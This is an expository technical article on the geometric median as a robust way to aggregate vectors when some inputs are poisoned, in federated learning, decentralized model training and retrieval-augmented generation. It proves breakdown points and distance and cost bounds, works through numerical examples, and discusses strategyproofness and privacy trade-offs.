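# How aggregation by minimising a sum of distances withstands poisoned inputs

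## Combining vectors when some of them are hostile

Robust aggregation combines many vectors into one when some of their sources may be faulty or malicious. A vector here is a list of numbers, often a very long one, such as the proposed changes to a model's parameters or the numerical code that a language model computes for a passage of text. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns n received vectors into one. Most systems use the average. The *geometric median*, an old alternative from geometry and statistics, is the point with the smallest total distance to all the received vectors. Researchers have adopted it for settings where some sources may not be trustworthy.

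### Where the vectors come from

Much of the work concerns federated learning, a way to train one model on data that never leaves its owners' devices. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed it for mobile devices in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). In each round of training, a server sends the current model to a group of devices, each device does some training on its own data, and the server combines the results into the next version of the model. In some designs, each device returns a gradient, which is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the model's error fastest, and the server steps the opposite way. In others, each device trains for several steps and returns its new parameters. The server usually averages the gradients or parameters it receives. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) describes averaging as the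 most widely deployed rule in the field and also as not robust.

Strangers now train language models over the internet in much the same way. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) with contributors who could join or leave without approval. Each contributor trained for 30 steps, then submitted a compressed record of how its parameters had changed. Every copy of the model then applied the average of the selected submissions. *Agora* (2026) reports a smaller open run that trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model for 40 days with 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards.

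A newer case is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up the documents most relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. Anyone who can write to the document collection can plant a false answer there. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) represents each retrieved document as a vector, the shift it causes in the internal state of a separate language model when added to the question. After some cleaning, it takes the geometric median of these shifts as a reference point and drops documents that deviate too far from the consensus. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings of the passages themselves, but it looks for the smallest ball that holds more than half of the candidate combinations of passages rather than minimising a sum of distances.

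### One vector is enough to control an average

An attacker who controls one of n vectors and knows the sum of the others can make the average equal any target U. The attacker sends n times U minus that sum, so the other vectors cancel. For example, if nine of ten workers send (1, 0) and the tenth sends (−19, 0), the average is (−1, 0), and the model takes a step of the correct length in the opposite direction. If the attacker can only guess the sum of the other vectors, the average misses U by 1/n of the error in the guess.

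*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves the same for every rule that multiplies each vector by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the results. The server could set the attacker's weight to zero only if it could detect which worker was the attacker. Averaging a random subset is no better if the attacker knows the server's random choices. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) allows for such an attacker.

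Some systems still average the vectors but limit the length of each one. Lidin and colleagues scale each submission relative to the median length, so that no participant dominates through size. Quan and colleagues clip unusually long shifts before subtracting an average. If no vector can be longer than c, then f injected vectors out of n contribute at most fc/n to the average. This limits how far an attacker can move the average, but the attacker still chooses the direction.

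### The adversary

Let n be the number of vectors received. The adversary controls f of them, the *injected vectors*, which can be anything. The remaining n − f are the *honest vectors*, which come from sources that follow the rules.

Computer scientists call a participant *Byzantine* if its behaviour has no restrictions, and the standard model also assumes that such participants know a great deal. In Blanchard and colleagues' version, the attackers know the aggregation rule, see the vectors that everyone else has proposed, and collaborate. Chen and colleagues also give the attacker knowledge of all the training data and let it control different machines in different rounds. *ProDiGy* (2025) assumes the same full knowledge and collusion, with f below half of the total. The adversary cannot alter an honest vector in transit or interfere with the server's computation.

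Few real attackers have this much power. Quan and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker has no access to the model that produces their vectors. Some bad updates have no attacker behind them at all. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, list sensor malfunctions and hardware bugs beside deliberate corruption, and they grade the deliberate kinds by what the attacker must be able to do:

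- In static data poisoning, a device alters its training data before training starts and then follows the protocol faithfully.
- In adaptive data poisoning, it alters the data afresh in each round after reading the current model.
- In update poisoning, it ignores the training procedure and sends whatever it likes.

A guarantee against f arbitrary vectors, chosen with full knowledge, covers all of these cases as long as no more than f devices are corrupted. The method of Pillutla and colleagues does not extend to fully Byzantine devices. To keep individual updates private, the server has access only to averages, so the devices must take part in several rounds of averaging, and a Byzantine device could cheat during those rounds. This problem does not arise when each source sends one vector and a trusted server does the rest of the computation.

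Papers also differ on whether the injected vectors replace honest ones or are added to them. An attacker who compromises two phones out of ten replaces two honest vectors and leaves eight. If the attacker instead registers two new participants in an open network of ten, the server receives twelve vectors, ten of them honest. *Distributed Robust Learning* (Feng, Xu and Mannor, 2015) adds outliers to a fixed number of authentic samples. Retrieval can involve both addition and replacement. In the setting of Tan and colleagues, the attacker adds passages to the collection, but the system retrieves a fixed number K, so each planted passage it retrieves displaces an honest one. The distinction matters when tolerance is given as a number of attackers, because making up half the vectors in a group of ten takes five replacements or ten additions. It matters much less when tolerance is given as the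 share f/n, with n counting every vector received, because that share is one half in either case.

Statisticians measure a rule's tolerance by its *breakdown point*, the smallest fraction of injected vectors that can move the output arbitrarily far. *Breakdown and Groups* gives the replacement version for finite samples, citing Donoho and Huber (1983). A single vector can move the average of n vectors arbitrarily far, however large n is, so the average has a breakdown point of 1/n, which textbooks round to zero. The geometric median has a breakdown point of one half.

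If an aggregation rule's output shifts along with its inputs when they all shift together, the rule cannot withstand half of those inputs being hostile. Suppose that five honest vectors lie close together and five injected vectors copy their arrangement a million units away. The server would receive the same ten vectors if the two groups swapped places, so it cannot tell which group to stay near. A rule that always returned zero would avoid this problem, but only because it ignores its input.

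### The geometric median

Write the received vectors as v₁, …, vₙ and the straight-line (Euclidean) length of a vector as ‖·‖. For any point x, the *total objective* is the sum

F(x) = ‖x − v₁‖ + ‖x − v₂‖ + … + ‖x − vₙ‖,

with the injected vectors included. A geometric median is a point that makes F as small as possible. It need not coincide with any of the received vectors.

On a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median. Moving x a small step to the right increases its distance to every point on its left by the length of the step and decreases its distance to every point on its right by the same amount. The move reduces the sum as long as more points lie to the right than to the left, so the sum is smallest at the middle point. With an even number of points, the sum is smallest everywhere between the two middle ones, and each position there is a geometric median.

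That kind of tie can occur only when all the received vectors lie on one line. Along a straight line that misses a point v, the distance to v curves strictly upwards. If the vectors are not all on one line, every straight line misses at least one of them, so F curves strictly upwards along every line and has only one lowest point, the geometric median. Pillutla and colleagues assume that the vectors are not all on one line and consider this reasonable for federated learning.

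The average instead minimises the sum of *squared* distances, which one can check by setting the derivative, 2(x − v₁) + … + 2(x − vₙ), to zero. Squaring gives distant vectors much more influence. A vector 1,000 units away adds 1,000 to the sum of distances but a million to the sum of squares, so minimising the squares moves the average a long way towards that vector.

The problem is much older than machine learning. According to Cohen, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time*, Pierre de Fermat posed it for three points in the early 1600s, and Evangelista Torricelli found a ruler-and-compass construction in the same century. Alfred Weber studied a version with weighted distances in his 1909 book on where to locate industry, and the problem is still called the Fermat–Weber or Weber problem. Endre Weiszfeld published the best-known algorithm in 1937. It improves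 a guess step by step. Some such procedure is necessary because, even for five points, no general formula using only arithmetic and roots gives the answer. In 1948, J. B. S. Haldane treated the minimising point as a multivariate median in statistics.

### Ten vectors, two of them injected

A small example shows how the average and the geometric median respond differently to hostile vectors. Eight honest vectors are evenly spaced on the unit circle centred at the origin, with one of them at (1, 0). Their average and geometric median are both the origin. The adversary adds two more vectors, both at (R, 0), so n is 10 and f is 2. Quan and colleagues plot a real case with the same proportions, in which a system retrieved ten documents for the question of which group sang "Stairway to Heaven" and two were poisoned.

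The average of the ten vectors is (R/5, 0), which moves outwards without limit as R grows. In this symmetric arrangement, the geometric median stays fixed at about (0.49, 0) for every R from 1 upwards, because a vector's pull on the minimiser depends only on its direction. A lemma in Feng and colleagues covers arrangements without this symmetry. If eight of ten vectors lie within distance r of some point, the geometric median of all ten lies within about 1.03r of that point, wherever the other two are.

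A measure of the damage must exclude the injected vectors. The *honest cost* of a point is therefore the sum of its distances to the honest vectors. At the origin it is 8, the lowest possible value here. The table gives the honest cost for both rules, along with the minimised total objective.

| R | Average: distance from origin | Average: honest cost | Geometric median: distance from origin | Geometric median: honest cost | Smallest total objective |
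|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 8.08 | 0.49 | 8.48 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 17.0 | 0.49 | 8.48 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 160.1 | 0.49 | 8.48 | 207.5 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1,600 | 0.49 | 8.48 | 2,007.5 |

In the top row, where the injected vectors are close to the honest ones, the average moves somewhat less than the geometric median, and it keeps this advantage until R reaches about 2.4. The geometric median's larger shift here is the trade-off for its protection against remote vectors.

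The last three columns measure different effects on the geometric median. Its output moves by 0.49, and no further however large R becomes. The sum of distances to the honest vectors rises by 6 per cent, from 8 to 8.48, and then stays there. The total objective grows by 2 for every unit added to R, because it includes the full distances to the two receding vectors. An operator who took a high total as a sign of a corrupted answer would raise the alarm at R = 1,000 and see little wrong at R = 1, although the answer is the same point in both cases.

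## Why distance gives an injected vector no extra pull

In the ten-vector example, the two injected vectors moved the geometric median by the same 0.49 at R = 1 and at R = 1,000. This is because a vector's pull depends on its direction, not its distance. When a point x takes a small step directly towards a vector v, its distance to v falls by the length of the step, whether v is one unit away or a million. If the step is at an angle θ to the direction of v, the distance falls by the length of the step times cos θ. Each received vector therefore pulls on x with a force of exactly one.

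The average, which minimises squared distances, puts no limit on a vector's pull. Moving towards a vector reduces the squared distance at a rate of twice the distance, so a vector a thousand times as far away pulls a thousand times as hard.

### The pulls must cancel

For a point x that coincides with none of the received vectors, let uᵢ be the vector of length one that points from x towards vᵢ:

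uᵢ = (vᵢ − x) / ‖vᵢ − x‖.

The sum of these unit vectors is the combined pull on x. If it is not zero, a small step in its direction lowers the total objective F, so x is not a geometric median. If it is zero, no small step lowers F, and because F never curves downwards along any line, no large step does either. Away from the received vectors themselves, the geometric medians are therefore exactly the points where

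u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ = 0.

*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) treats this equal pull as a principle of fairness, "one voter, one vote with a unit force". In the ten-vector example, the two injected vectors pull right with a total force of 2. The median settles at (0.49, 0) because the eight honest vectors pull left with a total force of 2 at that point. Moving the injected vectors further out along the same line changes neither force.

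The condition needs a correction when the median coincides with a received vector, because there is then no direction from the median to that vector. If k of the received vectors lie at x, a step of length s in any direction from x adds ks to their part of F. The step can lower F only if the combined pull of the other vectors is longer than k, so x is a geometric median exactly when the unit vectors from x towards the other inputs add up to a vector of length k or less. *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (Minsker, 2015) includes the same correction as a term that counts the inputs at the median. If nine honest vectors agree exactly and one injected vector lies elsewhere, the median stays at the nine, because the injected vector's pull has a length of only one.

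Rearranging the condition gives the median as a weighted average of the received vectors, with each weight proportional to one over the vector's distance from the median. A vector at distance 1,000 gets a thousandth of the weight of a vector at distance 1. As Minsker points out, the median therefore always lies in the convex hull of the received vectors, including the injected ones. The convex hull is the smallest region that contains all the vectors and the straight line between any two of its points.

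### How far a minority can move the median

Suppose that all the honest vectors lie within distance r of some point z, and write α = f/n for the injected share, with α below one half. Minsker proves that the geometric median x* then satisfies

‖x* − z‖ ≤ r(1 − α)/√(1 − 2α).

The proof compares the honest pulls with the injected ones. Let D be the distance from x* to z. If D is at most r, the bound holds because the factor multiplying r is at least 1. The remaining case is when x* lies outside the ball of radius r around z.

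1. Seen from x*, the ball fills a cone around the direction of z. A line along the edge of the cone touches the ball at a right angle to the radius, so the angle θ between this line and the direction of z satisfies sin θ = r/D.
2. Every honest vector lies inside the cone. The part of its pull that points towards z is therefore at least cos θ = √(1 − r²/D²), and the honest vectors together pull towards z with a force of at least (n − f)√(1 − r²/D²).
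3. The injected vectors can pull away from z with a force of at most f. This remains true if x* lands on some of them, because each of those resists a step with a force of one.
4. At the median the honest force cannot exceed the injected force, so (n − f)√(1 − r²/D²) ≤ f. Dividing by n − f and squaring gives 1 − r²/D² ≤ α²/(1 − α)², which rearranges to the bound.

The argument does not use the positions of the injected vectors. Feng and colleagues give 1.03r for eight honest vectors out of ten, which is the case α = 0.2.

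The point z can be any point that the honest vectors cluster around, such as their average or the true gradient that each of them estimates from its own data. The bound loosens as r grows, and r tends to grow with the number of dimensions because honest vectors differ a little in every coordinate. If the honest vectors are identical, r is zero and the median equals them.

The Euclidean proof relies on angles, which many other ways of measuring distance lack. For a general norm, such as the largest difference in any one coordinate, Minsker gives the looser factor 2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α).

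| Injected share α | Euclidean distance: (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α) | General norm: 2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 2.25 |
| 0.2 | 1.03 | 2.67 |
| 0.3 | 1.11 | 3.50 |
| 0.4 | 1.34 | 6.00 |
| 0.45 | 1.74 | 11.00 |

The looser factor follows from the triangle inequality, which *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) uses in this way for the Euclidean median. Moving from z to x* reduces the distance to each injected vector by at most D, so by at most fD in total. The same move raises each honest distance from at most r to at least D − r, a total increase of at least (n − f)(D − 2r). Since x* minimises the sum of distances, the increase cannot exceed the decrease, so (n − f)(D − 2r) ≤ fD, which gives D ≤ 2r(n − f)/(n − 2f). As α shrinks to zero, this factor falls only to 2, while the Euclidean factor falls to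 1.

Minsker uses the geometric median to estimate a mean from data with occasional extreme values, even when there is no adversary. Averages of such data are usually close to the true mean but occasionally far from it. Minsker therefore splits the sample into groups, averages each group, and takes the geometric median of the group averages, which is close to the true mean whenever enough of the group averages are. With Minsker's choice of constants, 16 groups are enough for 99 per cent confidence, and the error bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The argument still works if outliers of any kind corrupt up to about 32 per cent of the groups, although reaching the same confidence then takes more groups.

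### Ten vectors that reach the bound

An example with ten vectors shows that no smaller Euclidean factor would be correct for α = 0.2. In this example, r = 1 and z = (1.033, 0). The two lines from the origin that are tangent to the ball around z touch it at (0.065, 0.25) and (0.065, −0.25). Four honest vectors are at each of these points, and the two injected vectors are at (−R, 0) for any positive R.

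Each of the eight honest vectors pulls the origin with a rightward component of 0.25, so together they pull right with a force of 2. Their upward and downward components cancel. The injected vectors pull left with a force of 2, so the forces balance and the origin is the geometric median. Its distance from z is 1.033, exactly the limit.

Choosing a large R does not help the adversary here. It reaches the bound because the honest vectors all lie along the edge of the cone and so pull towards z as weakly as the ball allows. An adversary does not usually control how the honest vectors are arranged. In the ring example, which had the same n and f, the median moved by only 0.49.

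### Why the breakdown point is one half

When fewer than half the vectors are injected, the bound is a fixed multiple of r for any given share, so the adversary cannot drive the median arbitrarily far. Once the share reaches one half, the adversary can put all its vectors at a single point p, as far away as it likes. The honest vectors' combined pull at p has length at most n − f, which is no more than f, so p is a geometric median by the corrected condition.

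The earlier case of two equal clusters showed why no rule whose output shifts with its inputs can do better. To make this precise, let m be n/2 rounded up, and suppose that replacing m of the vectors can never move the rule's output by more than some distance M.

- Shift m of the vectors by a distance s and leave the other n − m where they are. By assumption, the output is within M of the original output.
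- Now slide the whole collection back by s. The m vectors return to their original places, and only the other n − m, which is no more than m, are out of place. The output must again be within M of the original.
- Sliding the collection moved the output by exactly s, so s can be at most 2M. But nothing limits s, so the assumption is false.

The bound on the breakdown point is therefore m/n, which is 5/10 for ten vectors and 6/11 for eleven. Rousseeuw (2005), in *Discussion of “Breakdown and Groups” by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, traces this bound to a 1982 paper by David Donoho and notes that some rules attain it. Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw (1991), in *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices*, derived breakdown points for several types of estimator and showed the role of different kinds of equivariance.

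The geometric median follows shifts and rotations of the data, but not a change of units in one coordinate. If an engineer measures one parameter in thousandths, differences in that parameter dominate every distance, and the median generally changes by more than the unit conversion. Some rules do follow every such rescaling, but the usual ones tolerate fewer corrupted vectors. In k dimensions they break down at a fraction of about (n − k + 1)/2n, which for 20 vectors in ten dimensions is 5 out of 20 instead of 10. Rousseeuw proves that any rule of this kind with a higher breakdown point must sometimes give an answer at the edge of the data, arbitrarily close to the edge, or outside the data. These results also assume more vectors than dimensions, whereas a federated server typically receives far fewer vectors than the model has parameters.

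### Other costs with a limited pull

The breakdown result requires only that the pull be bounded, not that it be constant. Schötz (2025), in *Transformed Fréchet Means for Robust Estimation in Hadamard Spaces*, studies rules that minimise a sum of costs, where a vector at distance x has cost τ(x) and pulls with strength τ′(x). The function τ is convex, and its slope τ′ rises ever more slowly or levels off. If the slope is bounded, the rule has a breakdown point of one half. The result holds in Hadamard spaces, where triangles are at least as thin as flat ones. These include ordinary Euclidean space, its infinite-dimensional versions and a space of evolutionary trees.

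To compare the aggregation rules, suppose nine vectors lie at the origin and a tenth lies at a very large distance R. Each rule's output lies where the vectors' pulls balance.

| Cost of a distance x | Pull at distance x | Distance of the output from the nine vectors |
|---|---|---|
| x² (the average) | 2x | R/10 |
| x^1.5 | 1.5√x | R/82 |
| √(1 + x²) − 1 | x/√(1 + x²) | never more than 0.112 |
| x (the geometric median) | 1 | 0 |

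Raising distances to the power 1.5 instead of squaring them reduces the damage considerably, but a single vector can still move the output without limit. Schötz recommends such powers for heavy-tailed data, where extreme values are genuine and the answer should reflect them. The loss √(1 + x²) − 1, where x is a vector's distance from the output, behaves like x²/2 when x is small and like x when x is large, so it averages nearby vectors but limits the pull of remote ones.

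### The median can leave the honest vectors' hull

The median can lie outside the region that the honest vectors span, even when its distance from them is bounded. Computer scientists who study agreement between unreliable machines often require *convex validity*, meaning that the output must lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors. The geometric median fails this test in a construction by Cambus and colleagues. In the ten-vector version, four honest vectors lie at (0, 0), three more at (1, 0), and three injected vectors at (0, 1). The honest hull is the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), so any output with a non-zero second coordinate is outside it. The four vectors at the origin can hold the median there against a pull of up to 4, but the other six pull diagonally with a force of 3√2, or about 4.24, so the median moves to about (0.05, 0.05). In larger versions of the construction,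 it approaches (0.21, 0.21).

The output changes the second coordinate even though every honest source proposed no change to it. This could matter if a coordinate has a meaning of its own.

A rule can guarantee convex validity only if f is below n/(d + 1), where d is the number of dimensions. For example, if three received vectors form a triangle and one of them is injected, the honest hull is the side joining the other two. Any of the three could be the injected one, so the output would have to lie on all three sides at once, and no point does. With ten vectors in nine or more dimensions, no rule can guarantee convex validity if even one vector is injected.

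Cambus and colleagues therefore propose a test based on the smallest ball that contains all the honest vectors. Requiring the output to lie inside that ball still limits f severely in high dimensions. But if the output may lie up to c times the ball's radius from its centre, some rule succeeds whenever the honest vectors are a majority. The best rule keeps c below √2. To find its output, the server must compute the smallest ball around every group of n − f received vectors. There are 45 such groups when n is 10 and f is 2, and about 5 × 10²⁰ when n is 100 and f is 20.

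For the geometric median, their theorem gives c = 2(n − f)/(n − 2f), or 2.67 for two injected vectors out of ten. Minsker's Euclidean lemma improves this to 1.03, because z can be the centre of the smallest ball. The improved factor exceeds √2 once the injected share passes about 41 per cent and grows without limit as the share approaches one half, whereas the best rule's factor stays below √2 over the whole range. Cambus and colleagues also show that the median cannot guarantee c = 1.08. In their example, about a third of the vectors are injected and the median lies 1.086 radii from the centre. The lemma's bound at that share is 1.15.

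### One honest vector can tip the balance

The bound limits where the median can be, but the median can still jump from one side of the permitted region to the other. In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) examine how far the output can move when only one honest participant's vector changes. They assume that every vector has length C or less. In their example, three honest vectors lie at (C, 0), while one honest and one injected vector lie at (−C, 0). The median is at (C, 0), where the majority is. If one of the three honest vectors moves to (−C, 0), the majority is then there, and the median moves there too. It moves a distance of 2C, the largest possible within a ball of radius C.

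The injected vector in this example coincides with an honest one, so it is not an outlier. A fifth honest vector in the same place would have had the same effect, so the sensitivity comes from the median itself. An adversary, however, can create a near-tie where there was none. Suppose 501 honest vectors lie on one side and 250 on the other. An adversary with 250 vectors can put them all on the smaller side, making the count 501 to 500, so that a single honest participant decides the result.

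This sensitivity makes it harder to protect participants' privacy. User-level differential privacy is a guarantee that published results reveal very little about whether any one participant took part. A server usually provides it by adding random noise in proportion to the largest change that one participant can cause. For the average, that change is at most 2C/n. For the trimmed mean, which discards the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest, it is 2C/(n − 2f). If the attacker's share stays fixed, both limits shrink as the group grows, but the geometric median's limit stays at 2C. With 1,000 participants and 250 attackers, the median needs 500 times as much noise as the trimmed mean. In experiments of that size, Xiang and colleagues found that the trimmed mean reached a useful accuracy with the noise added, but the geometric median did not.

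### A participant can gain by misreporting

Some participants misreport to bring the result closer to their own preference rather than to wreck it, for example when users vote on how a platform should moderate content. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can bring the output closer to their preferred vector by reporting a different one. The ordinary median of an odd number of reports on a line is strategyproof, but the geometric median in two or more dimensions is not.

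El-Mhamdi and colleagues use three participants to show that one can bring the median closer to their preference by misreporting it. One participant reports (0, 0), and another reports a vector so far to the right that its pull is always due right. Three unit pulls cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart, so the median must lie on a line that rises from (0, 0) at 60 degrees. The third participant prefers (0, 1.73). An honest report puts the median at (0.5, 0.87), 1 unit from that preference. The nearest point on the line is (0.75, 1.30), which is 0.87 away, and the participant can move the median there by reporting (0.25, 2.17) instead. The honest report therefore leaves the median about 1.15 times as far from the participant's preference as the dishonest one.

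El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no fixed factor bounds the possible gain from misreporting across all arrangements. A single participant can bring the median to any point where the others' combined pull has a length of one or less, because a report at that point can offset a pull of up to one unit and hold the median there. The proof uses arrangements in which the other reports lie almost along one line. The set of reachable points is then a very flat ellipsoid, and an honest report can put the median at a point on it much further from the participant's preference than the nearest one.

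Large gains require the preferred vector to lie in a very precise place. In a large group, if the other participants' reports are independent draws from a sufficiently smooth distribution in five or more dimensions, then with high probability the gain stays below a factor that depends on how unevenly the reports spread in different directions. This unevenness could grow over time, because a strategic participant does best by reporting a vector closer to the directions in which the others already disagree most, which makes the reports more uneven and increases the next participant's incentive to do the same. One proposed remedy is to rescale the space before computing the median and undo the rescaling afterwards, so that a pull along the most contested directions counts for less.

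## Whether the objective can be inflated without bound

An adversary with a single vector can make the smallest total objective as large as it likes. But if fewer than half of the vectors are injected, the honest cost of the geometric median has an upper bound that doesn't depend on where they are placed. In the ten-vector ring, the smallest total kept growing with R while the honest cost stayed at 8.48. Both effects follow from the triangle inequality, which states that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third.

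### One vector can inflate the total

Let v be an injected vector and let a be any honest vector. The triangle inequality gives ‖x − v‖ + ‖x − a‖ ≥ ‖v − a‖ for every point x. Both distances on the left are terms of the total objective F(x), and no other term is negative, so F(x) is at least ‖v − a‖ for every x. An adversary can therefore force the total to at least a million by putting v a million units from any honest vector, however many honest vectors there are.

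Several colluding vectors raise the total in proportion to their number. Let z now be a point with the smallest possible honest cost, and call that cost OPT. Suppose that f injected vectors, no more than half of the total, all lie at distance R from z. The total objective at z is OPT + fR, so the minimum cannot be higher. For a lower limit, pair each injected vector with a different honest one. The distances from x to the two members of a pair add up to at least the distance between them, which is at least R minus the honest member's distance from z. Adding up the f pairs gives

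fR − OPT ≤ smallest total objective ≤ fR + OPT.

For the ring at R = 1,000, where OPT is 8, the limits are 1,992 and 2,008. The actual total is 2,007.5, and almost all of it is the distance from the median to the two injected vectors. If the injected vectors lie at different distances from z, the sum of those distances replaces fR.

### The honest cost has a ceiling

Let x* be the geometric median, H(x) the sum of distances from x to the honest inputs, and D the distance between x* and z. Suppose f < n/2.

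1. Since x* minimises the total objective, F(x*) ≤ F(z). Moving from z to x* therefore cannot raise the honest cost by more than it shortens the distances to the injected vectors.
2. A move of length D shortens the distance to any one vector by at most D, however far away that vector is. So H(x*) ≤ OPT + fD.
3. For each honest vector, D is at most its distance from x* plus its distance from z. Adding this up over the honest vectors gives (n − f)D ≤ H(x*) + OPT.
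4. Combining steps 2 and 3 gives (n − f)D ≤ 2·OPT + fD, and therefore D ≤ 2·OPT/(n − 2f).
5. Putting this limit on D back into step 2 gives H(x*) ≤ OPT·n/(n − 2f).

The positions of the injected vectors drop out at step 2, and only their number remains. For ten vectors, the limits are as follows.

| Injected vectors f (n = 10) | Distance from z, at most | Honest cost, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 × OPT | 1.25 × OPT |
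| 2 | 0.33 × OPT | 1.67 × OPT |
| 3 | 0.5 × OPT | 2.5 × OPT |
| 4 | 1 × OPT | 5 × OPT |

These factors assume that the group of ten includes the injected vectors. If an adversary instead adds f vectors to h honest ones, n is h + f and the factor becomes (h + f)/(h − f). Adding two vectors to ten honest ones gives a factor of 1.5, whereas replacing two in a group of ten gives 1.67.

A similar question arises in research on where to build a shared facility. There, the honest vectors are people's locations, and the social cost is their total distance from the facility. *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ* (2025) analyses a mechanism that adds copies of a predicted best location, up to one for every real person, and takes the median in each coordinate. A bad prediction acts like a block of injected vectors, and the mechanism's "robustness" is the worst-case ratio of the social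 cost to the lowest possible. On a line, where the coordinate-wise and geometric medians coincide, adding one copy for every two people gives a robustness of (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 3.

If the server weights the vectors, for instance by how much data each device holds, the same steps work with total weights in place of counts. The injected vectors must then carry less than half of the total weight. If the server uses the data sizes that devices report without checking them, one device can exceed that limit by reporting a very large data set.

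### The same argument elsewhere

The derivation does not use angles or coordinates, so it also applies to objects that are not vectors. Nienkötter, Vega-Pons and Jiang (2025), in *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces*, prove the distance limit for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. One of their examples uses four rankings of five items, with the number of pairs that two rankings order differently as the distance. The consensus ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 is at distance 1 from each of the four, so OPT is 4. Adding the reverse ranking 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 can move the consensus by at most 2 × 4/(4 − 1), or 2.67, which means at most 2 because these distances are whole numbers. The consensus does not move at all, because each pair is still in its original order in at least three of the five rankings.

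Nienkötter and colleagues also compare the corrupted median with the median the server would have computed without tampering. The replaced vectors were honest before the attack and influenced that original median, so both medians can differ from the median of the untouched vectors. The limit therefore doubles to 4/(n − 2f) times the smallest cost for the untouched vectors. If the reverse ranking replaces one of the four rankings, this limit is 6. An earlier style of proof gives 15, which is no restriction because two rankings of five items can differ on at most ten pairs.

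Machine-learning proofs often measure distances from the average of the honest vectors instead of from z. Steps 1 to 4 work for any reference point if its honest cost replaces OPT. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses this version to bound the distance between the geometric median and the honest average. The proofs by Cohen and colleagues and by Cambus and colleagues use the same steps, with the largest honest distance from the reference point in place of the average one.

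All of these limits describe the worst case, and typical damage can be much smaller. On the ring, the median moved by 0.49, while the distance limit is 2.67 and Minsker's lemma, which does use angles, gives 1.03. Nienkötter and colleagues simulate 101 normally distributed numbers with a standard deviation of 5. If ten of these numbers move far away to the same side, the median typically shifts by about 0.7, while the theorem for replaced vectors allows about 18.

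### Ten vectors on a line that reach both limits

Some arrangements reach both limits. In one, five honest vectors lie at 0, three honest vectors lie at 1, and two injected vectors also lie at 1. The point with the smallest honest cost is 0, where OPT is 3. The server receives five vectors at 0 and five at 1, so every point from 0 to 1 has a total objective of 5 and is a geometric median. If the server's method returns 1, the honest cost is 5, which equals the limit of 10/6 times OPT, and the distance from z is 1, which equals the limit of 2 × 3/6. Nienkötter and colleagues use a general version of this arrangement to show that their distance limit for added vectors cannot be improved.

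The damage does not depend on how the server breaks ties. In a larger group with 499 honest vectors at 0, 301 honest vectors at 1 and 200 injected vectors at 1, the only median is 1. Its honest cost is 499 and OPT is 301, so the ratio is 1.658, just below the limit of 1.667.

No aggregation rule can avoid the problem entirely. Suppose five vectors are at 0 and five are at 1, and two of the ten are injected. Both injected vectors could be at 0 or both at 1, and the rule receives the same input either way. An output at the midpoint has an honest cost of 4 in both cases, which is 1.33 times OPT, and any other output does worse in one of them. For an even number of vectors, the same reasoning shows that no rule can guarantee a factor below (n − f)/(n − 2f). With four injected vectors out of ten, this lower bound is 3, while the geometric median guarantees a factor of 5. The median's guaranteed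 factor is always less than twice the lower bound.

The adversary succeeds here because the honest vectors differ. When they split almost evenly between two positions, their pulls on the minimiser nearly cancel, so a few injected vectors can determine the result. With five honest vectors at 0 and four at 1, a single injected vector can create a tie.

The honest cost does not capture all of this damage. In a construction by Allouah and colleagues, half of the honest vectors are at −1 and half at 1, and the injected vectors are also at 1. With 1,000 honest vectors and one injected vector, the median is at 1. The honest cost there is 1,000, the same as at every other point between −1 and 1, so it does not reflect that the attack has put the median one unit away from the honest average of 0. To follow the average gradient, a server needs a limit on that distance too, so analyses of training use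 a different measure.

### Squared distances offer no such ceiling

The proof fails at step 2 if the rule minimises squared distances, because a step towards a vector then reduces the squared distance to it by more when the vector is further away. The adversary can therefore offset any increase in the squared distances to the honest vectors by moving its own vector far enough away.

If f injected vectors lie together at distance R from the honest average, the average of all n vectors lies fR/n from the honest average. The sum of squared distances to the honest vectors then rises by (n − f)(fR/n)². On the ring this sum is 8 + 0.32R², or 320,008 at R = 1,000. The sum over all ten vectors is 8 + 1.6R², or 1,600,008. For large R, the honest vectors account for about a fifth of the inflated total, which is the injected share f/n. When the rule minimises plain distances, the honest vectors' part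 of the total stops growing as R increases, and the rest comes from the injected vectors.

Nienkötter and colleagues prove that, under a weak assumption about the space, squares, cubes and all higher whole powers of a distance are not robust. They believe practitioners often overlook this when choosing a distance function.

### At one half and beyond

Both limits contain n − 2f in the denominator, so they grow rapidly as f approaches n/2 and no longer apply once f reaches n/2. The following table shows the case where all the honest vectors are at 0 on a line and all the injected ones are at R.

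| Injected vectors f (n = 10) | Geometric median | Smallest total objective | Honest cost of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2R | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4R | 0 |
| 5 | anywhere from 0 to R | 5R | 0 to 5R |
| 6 | R | 4R | 4R |
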